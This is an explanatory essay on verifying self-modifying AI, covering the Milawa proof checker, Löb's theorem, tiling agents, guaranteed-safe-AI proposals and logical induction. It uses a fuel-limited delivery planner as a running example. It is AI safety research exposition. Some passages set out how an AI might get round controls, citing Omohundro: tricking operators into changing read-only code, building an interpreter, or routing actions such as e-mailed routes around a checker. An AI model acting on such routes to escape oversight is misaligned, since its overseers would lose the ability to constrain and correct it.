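Davis extended Milawa's proof checker through eleven levels. The second added 26 rules of basic logic, so a manipulation that had needed eight steps took one. Later levels added ways of splitting a problem into cases and simplifying expressions, and the eleventh can apply a whole sequence of proof strategies as a single step. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) measured the effect on one moderately difficult proof. At the first level, constructing the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. At the second, the finished proof took nearly nine hours to check, and at the eleventh it took less than three minutes.

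The fidelity claim is provable because it is about strings of symbols, not about whether formulas are true. It requires showing only that the original checker would accept some proof of each formula the new checker accepts. For each new rule, Davis wrote a function that expands one large step into small steps of the original logic, and proved that the result has the right conclusion and that the original checker accepts it. If every step in a proof can be expanded, so can the whole proof.

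Davis's supervisor, J Strother Moore, writes in the talk abstract *Milawa* that the long proof "does not have to be generated", because Davis has proved that it exists. The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent this, since Milawa never has to prove that everything its successor proves is true.

Even the first replacement took a lot of work. The proof of fidelity for the second level used 4,188 theorems and filled 1.7 gigabytes, and Davis and Myreen write that people had seriously doubted that anyone could produce it. All the levels together required 13,563 theorems.

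Later checkers in the chain are no less trustworthy than earlier ones. The second checker checks the proof that the third is faithful, but every formula the second accepts also has a proof that the first would accept. The project's page, *Milawa*, describes this as using A to verify B and B to verify C. Every claim that a checker is faithful refers back to A. Miller and colleagues' paperclip AI lacked this protection. It judged each change by the goal it had adopted in the previous change, and it ended up opposed to paperclips.

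A fuel routine could change by the same rule. Suppose the firm's original routine works out the fuel for each stretch of road from tables in which no entry is higher than 0.2 litres per kilometre. A faster routine could add up the distances and accept any list of routes that totals at most 2,000 kilometres. The slow routine would accept every list that the fast one accepts, and the firm can prove this without knowing whether the tables are right. The fast routine will reject some long downhill routes that the slow one would allow. The fidelity claim permits such losses, and Davis and Myreen note that a checker that accepted nothing would be safe to install, though useless.

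This leaves the question of whether the original checker is correct. Davis and Myreen used a second theorem prover, HOL4, whose logic is more expressive than Milawa's, to prove that Milawa never claims to have proved a false formula. Their proof extends down to the machine code. Developing and verifying Milawa and the software that runs it took about four person-years. The proof exposed two small bugs that many careful readers had missed in code written to be obviously correct, although neither seems to have let Milawa accept a false theorem.

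Davis and Myreen also list what people must still take on trust. HOL4 or their model of the processor might contain an error. The operating system almost surely has bugs, and one of their definitions might not express what they meant.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an intuition that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Milawa is some evidence against it, since the final checker is a complicated program and fidelity is a non-trivial property. But Davis designed the program so that he could prove things about it, and nobody has designed the parameters of a large neural network that way. People also wrote all eleven checkers, and the first could prove everything the eleventh can, given unlimited time and memory. Milawa became much faster, but its task stayed the same and never depended on what happens in the world.

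### Parts that nobody may change

Milawa lets its checker change but stops users from redefining the functions in its kernel, the program's small core. Without this restriction, a user could alter the original checker, and the fidelity claim would then refer to a different checker.

If a system can never change one of its parts, it can't improve that part. Schmidhuber makes this criticism of Marcus Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, which relies on an unchangeable proof searcher. He estimates that such designs are permanently slowed by a factor far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a slowdown that a Gödel machine could in principle remove.

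Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, describes a meta-architecture that designers could wrap around many different AI systems, with a frame that stays constant while the contents improve. He offers "an informal but careful argument", rather than a theorem, that such a system may be able to keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, still wants certain critical invariants to survive while a system upgrades itself in ways that its earlier versions would not have foreseen. As the title indicates, he now also considers goals that change in a moderated way.

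A designer can protect such a frame with external restrictions or make preserving it one of the system's goals. The simplest external restriction is to store the code in read-only memory. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro objected that an intelligent system would treat this as a problem to solve. If the benefit were large enough, it might alter the software that runs its code, or persuade or trick an operator into making the change.

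He expected internal prohibitions to do little better. A system that felt "revulsion" at editing its machine code could build a separate, improved system, or pass its work to outside assistants. It could also write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and put its improvements there.

A system can also run a changed copy of itself without editing itself, because a computer can treat any data as a program. Read-only code therefore limits what a system does only if every action has to pass through that code. Suppose the fuel routine is in read-only memory and is the only program that can send routes to the vans. The planner can simulate a copy of itself that ignores fuel, but the routine will block the copy's routes. If drivers also follow instructions sent by e-mail, the copy can e-mail its routes to them, and the fuel routine, though unchanged, will have nothing to check.

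Omohundro's objection is strongest when a limit stands between the system and its goal. If the limit is part of the goal, a realistic agent, in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, has a reason to defend it. How well the limit works then depends on its wording. Under "Never edit this file", the system could still change the interpreter that runs the file, edit a copy or use an outside assistant. "The fleet never burns more than 400 litres, whoever plans its routes" covers all three cases, but it is a statement about the fleet rather than the code, so checking it requires an accurate account of vans, roads and drivers.

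### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components that might together provide guarantees about the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's seventeen authors include Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

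For the delivery firm, the world model would describe how much fuel each van burns in different traffic and weather. The specification would be the 400-litre limit, and the verifier would have to prove that no list of routes the planner issues would use more than that. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, either a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

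They want the model to err on the side of caution where it can. Suppose a van burns between 0.15 and 0.25 litres per kilometre, depending on the wind. A cautious verifier uses 0.25 and allows the fleet 1,600 kilometres a day. The fleet then stays within its fuel limit for every value in the range, but on a day when the true figure is 0.2, it could have driven 2,000 kilometres, so the firm has given up 400 kilometres of driving.

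Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a simple statistical guarantee depends on conditions staying the same. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without failing probably fails less than once per million miles, but add that this may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The inference is weak even if other drivers don't change, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.

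Their model for progress is civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This supports using mathematical models, but it supports relying on proof less strongly, because engineers also test their materials and build in safety margins, and some modern bridges still fail.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that building AI to satisfy provable requirements is the only way to guarantee safe control of AGI. It argues that because no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible, people could demand a safety proof with each action an AI recommends, even if they didn't know how the AI worked.

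Requiring a proof for each action is a promising way to handle self-modification, because the check applies to the action rather than to the change in code. The thousandth version of the planner would have to attach a proof that, according to the world model, tomorrow's routes need at most 400 litres. A short program could check that proof without looking at the planner's code, so it wouldn't matter how often the planner had rewritten itself. The planner has to do the difficult work of finding the proof, and if it fails, only its routes are rejected. As with read-only code, the weakness is that the protection covers only actions that pass through the checker.

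### Where the model stops

A proof that an action is impossible shows only that it is impossible in a model. Tegmark holds that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely as formal systems. This is plausible for a memory chip, but much less so for delivery drivers. If they leave their engines running in December to keep warm, the fleet may burn 430 litres on routes with a valid proof that it will burn 390, because the model left out the heating.

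A better planner can make this worse. Some routes pass the check only because the model underestimates their fuel use. If those routes also deliver more parcels, a planner that searches harder is more likely to find them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

A perfect model would still need accurate data about the present. To predict tomorrow's fuel use, the firm would have to know each van's load and tyre pressure and the state of the roads. It can measure the first two. A proof about many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI would need data on what millions of people believe and intend, which nobody can measure in enough detail.

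Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of an AI that must never do anything that may plausibly harm a human. They cite theoretical proposals for defining harm and causation, but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. Their suggestions include defining harm for particular settings and using several specifications at once in case one is wrong. The second idea helps only if the specifications don't all share the same mistake.

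They also recommend assuming that powerful AI will create situations unlike any before. They see this as a problem for tests, since a test samples conditions that may not last. But it is also a problem for world models, because people build and check them with data from the same past. A cautious model covers surprises within the range its makers allowed for, such as an unusually strong headwind, but may fail on a kind of surprise they never considered.

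The best reply is that everyone relies on a model, whether or not they write it down. A firm that trusts a month of test runs is assuming that next month will be similar. A formal world model makes such assumptions explicit, so that other people can look for the false ones. Davis and Myreen defend their proof in a similar way, observing that someone who doubts it could also raise plenty of objections to any simpler checker. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't justify high confidence in the written one. That confidence should depend on how well the model's makers understand the part of the world it describes.

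Designers can sometimes make that part smaller. The firm could start each day with a total of 400 litres in the fleet's tanks and lock the pump, instead of modelling traffic, weather and drivers' habits. A proof about the fuel limit would then have to cover the pump, the lock, and whether a driver can buy fuel on the road.

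## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Milawa could replace its checker because the user had to prove only that the old checker would accept some proof of every formula the new one accepted. An agent that acts on proofs needs more than this before it hands over to a successor that does the same. It must be able to infer "these routes will be safe" from "my successor will have proved these routes safe". Löb's theorem blocks that inference when both agents use the same proof system.

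### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and proof a code number, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. Any proof system T that includes PA can therefore express statements about its own proofs. The notation T ⊢ A means "T proves A", and □A is the formula in T that means "a proof of A in T exists". The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

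Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. T can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A outright:

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

This is surprising, because mathematicians who use T believe "if T proves A, then A" for every statement A, including those that nobody has proved or disproved. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove this for any statement that it neither proves nor disproves. Gödel's theorem is the case where A is ⊥. "If T proves ⊥, then ⊥" means that T does not prove ⊥, which is to say that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

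Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A".

1. By construction, T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A).
2. From a proof of L, T could get a proof of □L → A. It could also get a proof of □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can carry out. Together these give a proof of A. T can formalise this whole argument, so T ⊢ □L → □A.
3. Now suppose that T ⊢ □A → A. Combined with step 2, this gives T ⊢ □L → A.
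4. By step 1, □L → A is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
5. Since T has a proof of L, T ⊢ □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 give T ⊢ A.

The argument applies to any statement A, so if T proved □A → A for every A, it would prove every statement it can express, true or false. The statements □A → A make up T's soundness schema. No consistent system of this kind can therefore prove all of its own soundness schema.

### Planner 1, planner 2 and Mill Road

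Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in their 2013 draft paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing important. Building another agent is an action, so it needs such a proof too.

Suppose that planner 1 is the parent and planner 2 is the child it might install. Both reason in the same system T, which contains PA and a description of the vans and roads. Safe(*r*) means that the list of routes *r* needs at most 400 litres. Each planner may issue a list only after finding a proof in T that the list is safe. Planner 2 searches faster, and one thing it might do next Tuesday is issue a list that sends van 7 down Mill Road. Before installing it, planner 1 has to prove that whatever planner 2 issues will be safe. The obvious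 argument runs:

1. Planner 2 issues a list *r* only after finding a proof in T of Safe(*r*).
2. So □Safe(*r*) holds for every list that planner 2 issues.
3. For every list *r*, □Safe(*r*) → Safe(*r*).
4. So every list that planner 2 issues is safe.

Planner 1 can establish the first line by reading planner 2's code, and the second follows. The third is part of T's soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the third line for the Mill Road list only if T can prove that the Mill Road list is safe. The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent T therefore cannot prove the line for every list. T would have to prove that every list is safe, including one that sends all twenty vans across the country on 3,000 litres, which T also proves is unsafe.

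Planner 1 has found no fault in planner 2. If planner 2 handed over Tuesday's list with its proof, planner 1 could check the proof line by line and reach the same conclusion. But next March's lists don't exist yet, and by Vinge's principle planner 1 can't expect to work them out beforehand. Although planner 1 can accept any proof it sees, it can't accept in advance whatever planner 2 may prove.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the problem extends beyond successors. Weaver imagines a machine with an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports a proof of a statement the machine needs, the machine learns only that the statement is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line before it can accept the statement, even though it knows how the check will turn out. The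 same problem arises when the machine itself proves that a proof exists. That argument might be short even if the proof it refers to is too long for anyone to write out.

In *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, each agent in a sequence must continue, quit or explode. An agent goes through pairs of actions and utilities, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that PA proves to be worth at least the paired utility. Sensible agents would continue for ever, but an agent can fail to trust the next one even though both reason in PA. The next agent may first look for a proof that exploding is worth a great deal. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists. But an agent that reasons in PA can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't rule out the explosion.

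People often suggest requiring a proof that each modification is safe. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that this requirement would make it possible to prove properties of a system that inspects and modifies itself. The requirement works well when a fixed checker examines each proof and the designers prove from outside, in a stronger system, that the checker is sound, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started from this requirement and found that it excludes too much. A planner could tolerate a few safe modifications having no proof, but Planner 1 can't even approve a planner that is exactly as careful as itself.

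The Gödel machine faces the same problem, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares pointed out in papers from 2014 and 2015. The machine compares switching to a new program with keeping the old one. If a rewrite leaves the proof searcher unchanged, the machine may be able to show that the same later rewrites will follow either way, so it can ignore them in the comparison. A rewrite that improves the searcher will lead to different later rewrites, and the machine must show that these will be good using only the fact that the new searcher will have proved them good. It may therefore be easier for the machine to approve small repairs than improvements to its proof searcher, which recursive self-improvement needs.

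### Weaker children

The simplest repair is to give the child a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the original system and T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀. A planner that reasons in T₁ has □₀Safe(*r*) → Safe(*r*) as an axiom, where □₀ means "provable in T₀", so it can complete the safety argument for a child that reasons in T₀. Likewise, T₂ adds the soundness schema for T₁, and so on.

Each replacement uses up one level. If the first planner reasons in T₅, its successors can reason in T₄, T₃, T₂, T₁ and T₀. The sixth planner, which reasons in T₀, can't approve any successor that reasons in T₀ or anything stronger. A firm that started at T₃₆₅ and replaced its planner every night would reach this limit after a year.

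Starting at an infinite level only postpones the problem. A system that contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can approve a child at any of those levels, but it must pick one. If it picks the millionth, only a million more replacements are possible. Higher infinite levels have the same drawback, because any descending sequence of levels is finite.

The children also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones in reply. The monster eventually dies, however badly the player chooses. PA can prove this for any particular height of monster, such as 300, but not for all heights at once. Adding the soundness of PA closes the gap, because PA can prove that it has a proof for each height. A parent that steps down a level therefore builds a child that can't prove some theorems the parent can, even though the system is supposed to improve.

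### Loosening the rule for action

The designers believe that T is sound, even if T can't prove it, so they might let planners act on slightly less than a proof of safety. Weaver considers a rule that lets a machine act on a proof of □A wherever it could act on a proof of A. The machine can then use its assistant's report instead of writing out the impossibly long proof.

The looser rule also fails when a machine can prove "A or □A" but can't prove either half. The machine should act in either case, but the rule doesn't allow it to. Allowing □□A, □□□A and so on doesn't fix this, since the machine may be unable to prove which of them holds. A parent has the same problem with a child that follows the looser rule, because the parent can't determine in advance how many boxes the child's proofs will contain.

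Another difficulty is that a planner might prove that, for each day *n*, T proves the routes on day *n* safe, and still be unable to prove that the routes are safe on every day. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better system could always make that step. Weaver gives a short proof that no consistent system T containing PA can. If a number *g* doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in T, T can verify this by calculation. If *g* does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that *g* doesn't code one. T can formalize this argument, so it proves that, for every *g*, T proves that *g* doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. If T could infer from this that no number codes such a proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids.

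A bolder rule goes badly wrong. Call a list of routes acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable:

OK(*r*) ↔ Safe(*r*) ∨ □OK(*r*).

The idea is that a chain of proofs about proofs should eventually reach a proof of safety. But the definition makes □OK(*r*) → OK(*r*) provable for every list *r*, so by Löb's theorem T proves OK(*r*) for every list. The 3,000-litre tour of the country therefore counts as acceptable, although the proof uses no information about fuel.

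Weaver's solution adds a new word to the language, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. If A holds, the system may conclude that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the extended system proves that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

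Planner 1 could then prove that any list planner 2 issues is assertibly safe. It couldn't conclude that the list is safe, so the designers would have to let it act on assertibility instead. If planner 2 may also act on assertibility, planner 1 can prove only that it is assertible that a list is assertibly safe, and each further generation can add another layer. Weaver regards any number of layers as an expression of trust in the original statement. That is reasonable if the starting system is sound, but the designers supply the final step from "assertible" to "true" when they write the rule.

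### An endless chain and a button nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted trust that would neither run out nor require a system to assume its own soundness. One idea is an endless chain in which T₀ assumes that T₁ is sound, T₁ assumes that T₂ is sound, and so on (the subscripts now count generations). In its simplest form the chain fails because T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every subscript in it by one. Since T₀ assumes that T₁ is sound, it can then prove its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

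Marcello's waterfall, named after Herreshoff, repairs this with a check at each generation. System Tₙ assumes that if the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then Tₙ₊₁ is sound. ZF is a standard set of axioms for set theory, much stronger than PA. Planner 7 decodes the number 7, finds no such proof, and may then trust planner 8. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every planner's check succeeds. But none of the systems can prove that every check will succeed, so T₀ can no longer raise all the numbers in its proofs by one.

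The waterfall is consistent. Suppose T₀ proved a contradiction. Some false step in that proof must have come from trusting T₁, so T₁ also proved something false. That falsehood must have come from trusting T₂, and so on without end. Every check along the way must therefore have succeeded, which would mean that ZF is consistent. This reasoning can be formalized in a system only slightly stronger than PA, so a contradiction in T₀ would let that system prove that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

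The drawback is that every planner in the chain would falsely believe that ZF contains a contradiction. T₀ can prove that if every check succeeded, it would be able to trust itself and would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that some check fails, and hence that ZF contains a contradiction, though no planner could ever name the number at which the check fails.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong which shows that the problem is not limited to ZF. If every system in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the systems have only nonstandard models. They can be true only of structures with extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number, so each system proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

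The paradox shows what such an error might do. One planner runs each day, forever, and one of them has to press a button, on any day. A planner leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later planner will press it. Today's planner reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or leave it because it has proved that a later planner will. Since tomorrow's planner uses a sound system, such a proof would be right. Either way, a later planner presses the button, so today's planner can leave it. Every later planner reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Each has proved that the button will be pressed on some day, but that day comes after every day that anyone could count to.

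A deadline removes the paradox. If day 100 is the last, the planner on that day can't leave the button to a successor, so it presses the button. Without a deadline, the argument leads from each day to the next and never reaches a day on which someone acts. Real agents may not need to worry about this, since no firm lasts forever and an agent that values an earlier press more than a later one has a reason not to wait. But even in the endless case, a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, so the logic has failed to capture something simple about good reasoning. A designer who wants each successor to trust the next indefinitely also can't rely on a known last day.

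### Promises for an unknown number of days

Parametric polymorphism, the other construction in the 2013 paper, lets every generation use the same system. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the system doesn't know. The new system, T_κ, has the extra axiom

if κ > 0, then □_κ A → A with κ − 1 in place of κ,

where □_κ means "provable in T_κ". A planner may rely on a proof in its own system, provided that it lowers κ by one wherever κ appears in the conclusion.

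This is enough if safety has a time limit expressed in κ. Suppose a planner must always prove that the fleet will stay within its limit for κ more days. On day 1, planner 1 needs safety up to day 1 + κ. Planner 2 will take over on day 2 and will act only on proofs of safety up to day 2 + κ. Planner 1 can rely on those proofs once it has lowered κ by one, which gives safety up to day 2 + (κ − 1), or day 1 + κ. Planner 2 can approve planner 3 by the same calculation, so the trust doesn't shrink from one generation to the next.

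The system is consistent because κ can be any whole number. If κ is 0, the extra axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms hold when κ is 5, then everything the system proves also holds when κ is 5, which is what the extra axiom states when κ is 6. By induction, the axioms hold for every whole number. Someone outside the system can therefore read κ in "safe for κ days" as any whole number, such as a million.

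The planner itself can't read it that way, because it has to allow for κ being 0, so it never concludes that the fleet is safe next week. If the goal is for someone to press the button within κ days, the planner can't leave it for tomorrow, because today might be the last chance. This avoids the paradox, but it would also stop the planner from postponing something for a good reason. It is also unclear what κ would mean to a real agent, or why an agent should care about exactly κ days. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as technical demonstrations that an agent can approve an equally strong successor, and neither is a plausible set of beliefs for a working AI.

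Fallenstein later found an endless chain of systems, the consistency waterfall, that avoids the earlier waterfall's false theorems by requiring less of each system. Each proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound. All the systems are in fact sound and contain PA.

To trust a successor's proof that something will never happen, a parent only needs to know that the successor's proof system is consistent. Suppose planner 2's system proves that the fleet never uses more than 400 litres a day, and suppose each day's fuel use can be calculated from the description of the vans in a finite number of steps. If the fleet used 430 litres on day 12, the system could also prove that by doing the calculation, and it would contradict itself. A parent that knows the system is consistent can therefore conclude that the fleet never exceeds the limit.

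The same argument fails for a promise that something will eventually happen, such as that every parcel will arrive. A parcel still missing on a given day does not refute the promise. A consistent system can be wrong about such promises. By Gödel's second theorem, PA stays consistent if we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and the resulting system proves that a contradiction exists when none does. So the consistency waterfall works better for the fuel limit than for deliveries. Its systems also get weaker with each generation, although they never drop below PA.

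In 2015 Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented a form of this trust in HOL4, the theorem prover that Davis and Myreen used to verify Milawa. Their program can infer A from "higher-order logic proves A". To avoid conflict with Löb's theorem, they assumed that a large cardinal exists, an infinite size so great that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. With this assumption, HOL4 can build a model of its own logic and show that whatever the logic proves without the assumption is true in the model. The trusting system is therefore stronger than the system it trusts, as in the repair with weaker children. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to a version of polymorphism by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their work showed that a real theorem prover can run these constructions. However, a firm that relied on them to approve a new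 route planner would have to accept assumptions beyond the usual axioms of set theory.

### Does an agent need to prove its logic sound?

Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, accepts all the theorems but denies that they create an obstacle. Whether a proof's conclusion is true of the world depends on what its symbols refer to, which the formal rules can't determine. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without error and still reach false conclusions about a game. Rogers sees this as a new form of Hume's problem of induction, because people go on reasoning even though nobody can prove from first principles that their reasoning fits the world.

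On this view, every agent that acts on its conclusions must already believe that its logic is sound, and it holds this belief outside the logic. The belief covers valid proofs from any source, so planner 1 can rely on planner 2's proofs for the same reason it relies on its own. Both planners can revise the belief if experience counts against it.

Abram Demski asked in the comments what this agent would do differently. If the agent adds "my logic L is sound" to its axioms, it gets a stronger logic L′. It can then trust agents that reason in L, but not agents that reason in L′, including itself. Demski couldn't see how the belief would help the agent decide to delegate anything if it stayed outside the agent's reasoning, in what he called its "back pocket".

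Rogers replied that planner 2's other beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L, and that a definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty. Demski used "trust" in a more practical sense, to mean a willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks, and he thought that the kind of formal agent in the 2013 paper does lack it. Much later he conceded that he had been too stubborn about this definition. He noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle to a naive design.

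Another reader suggested that the two were discussing different kinds of delegation, and this seems right. Suppose planner 2 has to submit every list with a proof in L, and a fixed program checks the proof before the vans move. Rogers's account then works, since the firm can believe in L without proving it sound, and planner 2 can reason in any way. This arrangement is enough for the delivery firm. But if planner 2 may also design planner 3 and decide what planner 3 will count as a proof, planner 1 has to judge reasoning that no fixed program will check. Planner 1's belief in soundness must then be written into the design as a definite rule for when to act. The rule that accepted the 3,000-litre tour also began as a way of expressing confidence in T.

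In the abstract of their 2015 paper, quoted in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They argue that proof was still the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason about a successor without predicting its actions in detail. According to Demski, Armstrong had observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

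## Trusting a successor without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust a successor without proving that all the successor's conclusions are true. It might act on 99% confidence in them. But it then needs beliefs about its own probabilities and its successor's. Ordinary probability theory has no tools for this, and adding them brings back the paradoxes of self-reference.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

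In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could write a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that probability allows something close to what Tarski had ruled out for truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

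Their system gives a probability P(A) to every sentence A in its language, including sentences about P itself. It must satisfy a reflection principle for all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(A) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(A) < *b*") = 1.

The quotation marks enclose a sentence in the system's own language. Suppose the delivery planner gives "tomorrow's routes are safe" a probability of 0.97. The planner is then certain that this probability lies between 0.96 and 0.98, and also between 0.9699 and 0.9701, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.97.

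This slight vagueness avoids the paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were 0.9, the planner would be certain that P(G) was between 0.8 and 0.95. It would therefore be certain of G, which would make P(G) 1. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) must be 1. The planner is certain of G, so it believes that P(G) is slightly less than 1. It is wrong, but by less than any amount it could name, because it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on.

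Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment exists and can be coherent, which means it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem a probability of 1. For each assignment, they considered the set of coherent assignments that describe it correctly in the sense of the reflection principle. A fixed-point theorem then shows that at least one assignment belongs to its own set.

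The proof gives no method for finding that assignment, and no program could compute it exactly. The planner would have to be certain of every theorem at once, even those whose shortest proof would take longer than the age of the universe to write out. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) compares this kind of system to prophecy because it can foresee the result of any computation, including its own. An agent with that power could foresee everything its successor would do, so it could easily trust the successor, but no realistic agent comes close to having that power.

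In 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined whether Löb's theorem would still hold for such a system, with "A has a high probability" in place of "A has a proof". Löb's proof relies on the fact that if a theory T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T. A system that follows the reflection principle has only approximate information about its own probabilities, so its reasoning about them has to allow a small margin. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but Löb's proof works only if it is zero.

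Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the claim that Löb's theorem holds for probabilities. Such a system can prove that 0 = 1 is false and that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1%. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 99%, then 0 = 1", because it can refute the condition. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would also have to prove 0 = 1. This argument doesn't work in Peano arithmetic, which can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

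This removes an obstacle to trust, but it doesn't show that any agent would trust its successor. As Demski notes, Armstrong did not go on to prove a positive result about tiling.

### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, which a computer could run in principle, that gives probabilities to logical sentences and revises them every day as it computes for longer. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 97 cents means a probability of 97%. The prices must be set so that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

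Suppose the firm asks each day whether that day's routes need at most 400 litres. The full calculation takes a month, and the answer is always yes. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make unlimited profits. So the price must approach a dollar, and the algorithm becomes confident of each day's answer long before it finishes the calculation.

A system that meets this standard is a logical inductor, and it learns to trust its later beliefs. In rough form, the self-trust property is:

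P_now(A | P_later(A) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If the planner learned today that next month it would give "the Mill Road list is safe" a probability above 95%, it would give that sentence a probability of at least about 95% now, without needing to see next month's reasoning. This resembles the inference that Löb's theorem prevented planner 1 from making, but with confidence in place of proof.

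The exact theorem is slightly weaker because some sentences refer to their own probabilities. Let A be the sentence "my later self will give A a probability below 50%". If the later self gives A 50% or more, A is false, so the present self shouldn't defer to the later self. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore used a condition that takes effect gradually near the threshold instead of switching on at an exact probability. They also showed that when a logical inductor considers a series of sentences, each claiming that the inductor gives it a probability below 80% that same day, the inductor's probabilities settle so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on.

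A logical inductor can also learn to trust a proof system. An inductor that reasons in Peano arithmetic becomes confident that the system has no proof of a contradiction within any computable length, though it never becomes certain that the system is consistent. It can learn to trust stronger systems in the same way.

These results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as ultimately impractical because it wastes computing power and has weak guarantees about how soon its beliefs become reliable. The firm couldn't tell whether the planner's self-trust would be justified by next March or only after a million years. The algorithm also forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions, and its self-trust property covers only its own later beliefs, whereas a successor may have a different design.

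Moving from beliefs to decisions proved difficult. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reading list, includes a June 2018 post by the contributor Diffractor, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", followed that August by a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling. By November 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling work who was still pursuing it.

### Trust as having no wish to modify

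In March 2025 Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published *Understanding Trust*, a set of what they called mathematical sketches about agents that maximise expected utility. The paper divides an agent into moments that each make one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. For example, Monday's planner trusts Tuesday's if it sees no advantage in changing what Tuesday's planner will do. The definition can also cover a person who is content to leave an AI as it is, or an AI that has no wish to influence a person who is about to switch it off.

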